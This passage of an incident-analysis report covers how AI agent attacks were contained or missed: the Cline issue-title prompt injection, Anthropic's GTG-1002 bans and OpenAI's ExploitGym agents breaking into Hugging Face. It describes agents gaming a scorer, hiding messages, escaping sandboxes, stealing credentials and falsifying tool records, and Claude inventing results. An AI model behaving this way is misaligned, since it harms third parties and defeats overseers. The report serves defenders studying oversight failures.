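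Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long organisations were exposed. Those already breached probably remained exposed after the bans, because there is evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, who would no longer have needed Claude. Each victim still has to remove the intruder from its own systems, since a ban only stops the attacker from using the provider's model.

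The number of targets the bans protected is also uncertain. Most of the 30 have no confirmed breach, but some attacks may have failed for other reasons. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the group had to check everything. These errors may have spared some targets, although Anthropic did not intend them as a safeguard.

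Anthropic is the only source for all of this, and it names no victims who could confirm the account. The company had reasons to play down a failure of its own safeguards, but it also uses the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude. The users were the attackers, so all the known harm fell on third parties.

### Newer cases, and the one that is missing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more operations of this kind, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include what CyberScoop describes as a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. But a provider can disrupt an operation after it has done damage, as happened with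 GTG-1002, so we can't tell from the number of bans how many came before users were harmed.

There seems to be no well-documented public case, up to December 2026, of a runtime monitor stopping a jailbroken agent in production before it caused harm. To establish one, a company would need to publish the harmful call the agent proposed, a record of the monitor rejecting it, and evidence that the attacker did not succeed by another route. Datadog's case comes closest. It had a real attack, a working monitor and precise times, but the monitor was checking incoming code, and its alert came after the command had run.

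Some attacks have probably been stopped before users were harmed. Monitors like Anthropic's auto mode block actions in real coding sessions every day, and attackers may have caused some of those actions. But unless someone investigates a block, the company won't know whether it stopped an attack or a mistake.

### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, a start-up that sells AI detection and response software (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026), keeps a ledger of public incidents. On 30 October 2026 it contained 59, all from between July 2025 and September 2026 (IT Brew, *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). The ledger covers any harmful action by an agent that its operator did not intend, whether or not the agent was jailbroken, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks on agents succeed.

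The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%) and the exact model and version in about seven (12%). Manifold's business benefits if customers believe companies reveal too little, but the incidents are public, so others can check its figures. The missing root causes matter most here because without them a reader can't tell whether a defence worked or the attacker made a mistake.

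The true median is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger is missing recent incidents that are slower to be disclosed. An incident from September 2026, for example, could enter the ledger by the end of October only if someone disclosed it within two months. The ledger also omits incidents that companies never disclose.

A long delay before disclosure can be justified. Publishing EchoLeak before Microsoft had fixed it would have helped attackers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that a company may need to contact its users before telling the public. Hal Lonas, technology chief at the identity-verification company Trulioo, accepts that disclosure involves trade-offs but still considers 70 days too long.

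Successful blocks are even less likely to become public. Companies usually have no duty to report them, and describing them could help the next attacker. Public cases can therefore give a badly distorted picture of how often defences fail. Suppose a defence stops 990 of 1,000 attacks and the other ten harm users. If companies disclose five of the harmful attacks but only two of the blocked ones, five of the seven public cases (71%) would involve harm, although the defence failed only 1% of the time.

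Publicity can also make defences look better than they are. Security vendors prefer to describe attacks that their products caught or could have caught, and Sharma repeatedly advertises his company's monitor in his article. Providers also choose which cases to publish. In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic says the cases it published in September "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. Because the public cases are distorted in both directions, they can show how containment works or fails but not how often it does either.

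### Design, discovery and luck

A good outcome is reassuring only if it would probably happen again, even if the attacker corrected a mistake and returned. At Datadog, the attacker did return. The first command failed and the second worked 18 minutes later, but the permissions limited the harm both times. This was containment by design, because the protection didn't depend on the attacker's competence or on anyone noticing the attack.

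No one has shown that Amazon's customers had such protection. If the code had worked, it would have delivered the instruction to the assistant, and the customers' safety would have depended on controls that the incident never tested. Another hackerbot-claw target, the programming project RustPython, was also lucky, because an encoding error stopped the attacker's command from running properly. Such errors may not stop an automated attacker for long. At awesome-go, a popular directory of programming resources, the first four attempts failed for technical reasons, but the attacker kept revising them and had stolen a token with write permissions by the sixth, 18 hours after starting.

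Discovery by outsiders, as with EchoLeak, depends partly on design and partly on luck. Microsoft's repair has a lasting benefit because attackers can no longer use that flaw. But it depended on honest researchers finding the flaw before an attacker did, and it didn't fix every weakness of the same kind. A company can improve its chances by making it easy and worthwhile for researchers to report problems, but it can't count on them finding a problem before an attacker does. In Amazon's case, researchers reported the problem after the code had shipped.

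GTG-1002 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Anthropic detected the group through a designed control and ended its use of Claude, but too late for some of the victims. The model also gave its operators false reports, which was luck rather than a designed control.

| | Amazon Q | EchoLeak | hackerbot-claw | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry route | A token in Amazon's build system with excessive permissions | Instructions in an email | Proposals and reports sent to public projects | A false pretext given to Claude Code |
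| First warning | Outside researchers, six days after release | Aim Security's report to Microsoft | At Datadog, a monitor's alert 33 seconds after the first proposal | Anthropic's detection of sustained activity |
| Time to stop | About a day after the warning | Fixed in May 2025, before publication | 11 hours at Datadog; at Aqua, the attacker still had access on 19 March | Ten days of investigation and bans after detection |
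| What limited the harm | An error in the attacker's code | Researchers found the flaw first, and one repair covered everyone | Permissions at Datadog; the model's refusal at ambient-code | The bans, and perhaps Claude's false reports |
| Who was affected | No customers, according to AWS | No known victims | Several projects, and Trivy's users | "A handful" of about 30 targets |
| Whose word | AWS, with public code to check | Aim on the flaw, Microsoft on the absence of attacks | Datadog, Aqua and StepSecurity, with some public GitHub records | Anthropic alone |
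| Main cause of containment | Luck | Outside discovery | Design at Datadog; not contained at Aqua | Detection by the provider, too late for some |

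## What went wrong when containment came late?

In two well-documented cases of late containment, people had a warning in time to prevent the harm. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, left a researcher's report unanswered for 39 days and then revoked the wrong credential. OpenAI's responders traced a suspicious network scan to a group of test agents but let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

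### A warning that nobody answered

Cline's users report bugs on the project's public GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the project began using Claude to sort these reports, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a report's title and have the agent carry them out.

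The agent had few permissions. It could read the project's code and edit bug reports, but not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that published Cline's releases, and an attacker could use that store to reach the publishing credentials. A review of the agent's own permissions would have missed this risk. Khan warned in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could have used the credentials to send malware to millions of developers.

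Khan, a security researcher, privately reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not answer that report or his last email, on 7 February, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The fix was easy, so the delay came almost entirely from Cline having nobody to handle such reports.

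Someone else may have found the flaw before Khan published it. According to the same timeline, the attacker posted a series of test reports on Cline's page, the last on 31 January. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of the project, so those reports were presumably not his.

### The token that Cline failed to revoke

Cline began replacing its publishing credentials on the day Khan went public. It replaced the two for its code-editor extension, but for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line tool, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

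Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. It differed only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. Rizwan doesn't say who noticed the release, so it is unclear whether any monitor did.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate by the blog grith.ai that the package was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was withdrawn. The number of people affected could be lower, because automated systems also download packages and one developer may install the tool on several machines. Cline gives no figure of its own.

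Rizwan describes the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and nobody took any user data. But grith.ai points out that OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the computer it runs on, and these users had not agreed to install it. The incident therefore counts as harm to users, though it was mild because of what the attacker chose to publish. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse under Cline's name.

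Rizwan's eight-hour exposure window covers only the time the bad release was available. If the theft of the token was the first harmful action, and the attacker stole it through this flaw, the window opened no later than 9 February, because Cline removed the vulnerable agent that day. Properly revoking the token that day would have prevented the release, even though the attacker had already stolen it.

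Cline now tests whether an old credential still works, rather than trusting a management page, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Responders to a hijacked mail assistant could likewise present the old token to the mail server and confirm that the server rejects it.

### OpenAI's alerts and decisions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, during tests of hacking ability from which OpenAI had deliberately removed its production safeguards. The agents were not jailbroken, but the case is useful here because OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the alerts its staff received and describes what they decided each time.

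In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it to reach the internet.

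| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still don't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects network scanning, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package service fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | They take it offline, revoke credentials and repair it; tests resume on 7 July |
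| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose security tools produce signals | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
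| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacts Hugging Face, realises that its own agents were probably responsible, and blocks the test entirely |

The responders on 27 June correctly determined that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the run could continue, but network scanning may have seemed normal in a hacking test. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the alert was correct and people had already investigated it.

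OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts from its new monitors is false. Under that rule, the run on 27 June should have stopped. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

### A repair to the wrong thing

The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt with the package service rather than the agents' behavior. Responders removed a password that the agents shared, blocked the routes they had exploited and reported the flaw to the service's developer. OpenAI then restarted tests with agents that still had impossible tasks and access to the repaired service. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

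Some of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Closing one route could not remove what the model had learned. A fix for the behaviour might have kept that model out of the tests, removed the unsolved tasks and treated any message between agents as a reason to stop. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

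The responders might have considered such a repair if they had known what the team in May had seen. OpenAI admits that when the leaders responsible for detection and response repaired the service, they did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both found the board, but the information didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart.

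The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report from September, describes evidence that the agents had already taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the evidence, believes that noticing the activity could have prevented the July attack. Other researchers agreed that the activity looked like probing, but none found evidence of a breach in May.

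Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI ran a huge number of agents, and even a good monitor produces many false alerts, so a few strange files may have been hard to pick out in May. That excuse is weaker for 27 June and 5 July, because by then people had investigated the alerts and found unauthorised activity.

### The victim knew first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents. The company could not identify the model behind them and thought it might be either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had already removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing which.

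OpenAI had records that could have linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked about the safety of its own data. It made the connection only on 20 July, nine days after the agents first broke in, when it told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of OpenAI's public presentation.

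The delay also harmed OpenAI. After the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, agents inside its systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. OpenAI's introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its list of events shows they began on the evening of 19 July. OpenAI did not finish shutting down all known work using the experimental models until 23 July, and it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

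Under OpenAI's new targets, a notification should take at most 30 minutes and a decision at most another 30. A one-hour response would have made a large difference at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to administrator control of several clusters. It would still be too slow for an attack like the five-minute theft from a cloud account described earlier.

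### Hugging Face's weekend alarm

Hugging Face also had a problem with escalation. According to its July disclosure, a system that uses language models to sort security alerts first revealed the attack. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, but summaries of it disagree about what failed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their severity in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system combined them but failed to alert the on-call team.

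In both versions, useful signals did not reach a person quickly enough. The weekend probably made this worse, since about two-thirds of the attackers' roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, according to noze's daily figures. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with language models, but commercial models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

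The analysis mattered for containment because the agents had encoded much of what they stole. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered. A company that replaced only the credentials found that way would have left the attacker with many that still worked, just as Cline left its attacker with one working token.

### Where the accounts differ

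Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

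Hugging Face's summary of the attack is consistent with OpenAI's account, despite two differences. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which refers to a single agent. Commands from hundreds of agents could easily look like the work of one to the victim. The summary also begins on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise, because it includes the time the agents spent setting up a base on another company's systems.

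The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers. But Wijk and colleagues found the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

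A second disagreement is over whether agents manipulated the records of their tool use. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful examples, all on a small scale. The two findings might be compatible if OpenAI's monitors use other logs, but an investigator who relied on the transcripts alone could still have been misled.

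No independent party has confirmed OpenAI's account of its alerts. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or response, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although the reviewers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

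OpenAI's admission about 27 June is believable because it reflects badly on the company. But Reuters' sources say the activity in May went beyond what OpenAI's report described, so the timeline may leave out other missed warnings.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of the safeguards it had left out. In Codex, its coding product, a second model reviews tool calls before they run if they need extra permissions. OpenAI gave this reviewer records of agents involved in the attack, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also built a new test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task. With the production harness and standing instructions, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. The report attributes this result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness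 in another.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and there are reasons to treat them as weak evidence. The company designed the tests after learning what the agents had done, and chose which records to use. It doesn't say how many records it used or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

Like other replayed tests, this one doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a block, and these agents were unusually persistent. After OpenAI closed one route on 5 July, they found another within days. A live reviewer might have done better than the replay suggests if an early block had stopped the whole attack, or worse if the agents had learned what the reviewer let through.

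The 100-fold reduction is encouraging, but it may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 700 agents joined the attack without the safeguards, that reduction would leave seven. Seven agents might never have organised an attack on that scale, since many of the 700 joined after reading messages from others. But a single agent could still have posted a stolen credential for the rest to use.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the team had already received an alert two weeks before. Another alert would have prevented the attack only if the responders had stopped the test this time.

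OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Only OpenAI can run these tests, because nobody else has the experimental model. It could make the results much more convincing by letting outsiders choose the records, measure false alarms and run live agents against the reviewer. Its cooperation with Wijk and colleagues shows that it can give outsiders the access they would need.

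### Wrong advice at Meta

An agent can also cause harm when it only gives advice. In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed an agent's wrong advice and exposed data inside the company for almost two hours. The case involved no jailbreak, and a monitor that checked only the agent's tool calls could have missed it because a person made the change. Companies therefore need to apply the same limits and checks to risky changes whether they are made by an agent or by an employee following its advice.

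### What carries over to jailbroken agents

The lessons about escalation apply to jailbroken agents with little change, because staff can follow OpenAI's new pause rule whatever caused the problem. Someone also has to read warnings from outside the company. Cline's warning came from a researcher, and a company whose mail assistant has been sending false payment details might first hear about it from a supplier.

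The lesson of 5 July also applies to jailbroken agents, although OpenAI needed to deal with a model that had learned to look for forbidden routes. Hostile text or a dishonest user causes a jailbroken agent's behaviour, so withdrawing one model isn't enough.

The 100-fold reduction is the result least likely to carry over to jailbroken agents. Standing instructions to stay within bounds may restrain an agent that would otherwise overstep to finish its task, but a jailbreaker deliberately tries to overcome them. The injection tests of Codex's reviewer described earlier are better evidence about hijacked agents.

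Monitoring an agent's reasoning could also be less effective when the agent believes a false pretext, as Claude apparently did in the GTG-1002 campaign. OpenAI's agents often wrote openly about cheating, but a deceived agent may write only that it is doing legitimate work.

A network scan by an ordinary company's mail assistant would be suspicious at once. The scan OpenAI's responders saw was harder to judge because it happened during a test in which agents were supposed to hack. But OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the logs, and could shut everything down itself. A company that rents its assistant may have to wait for the vendor to stop it.
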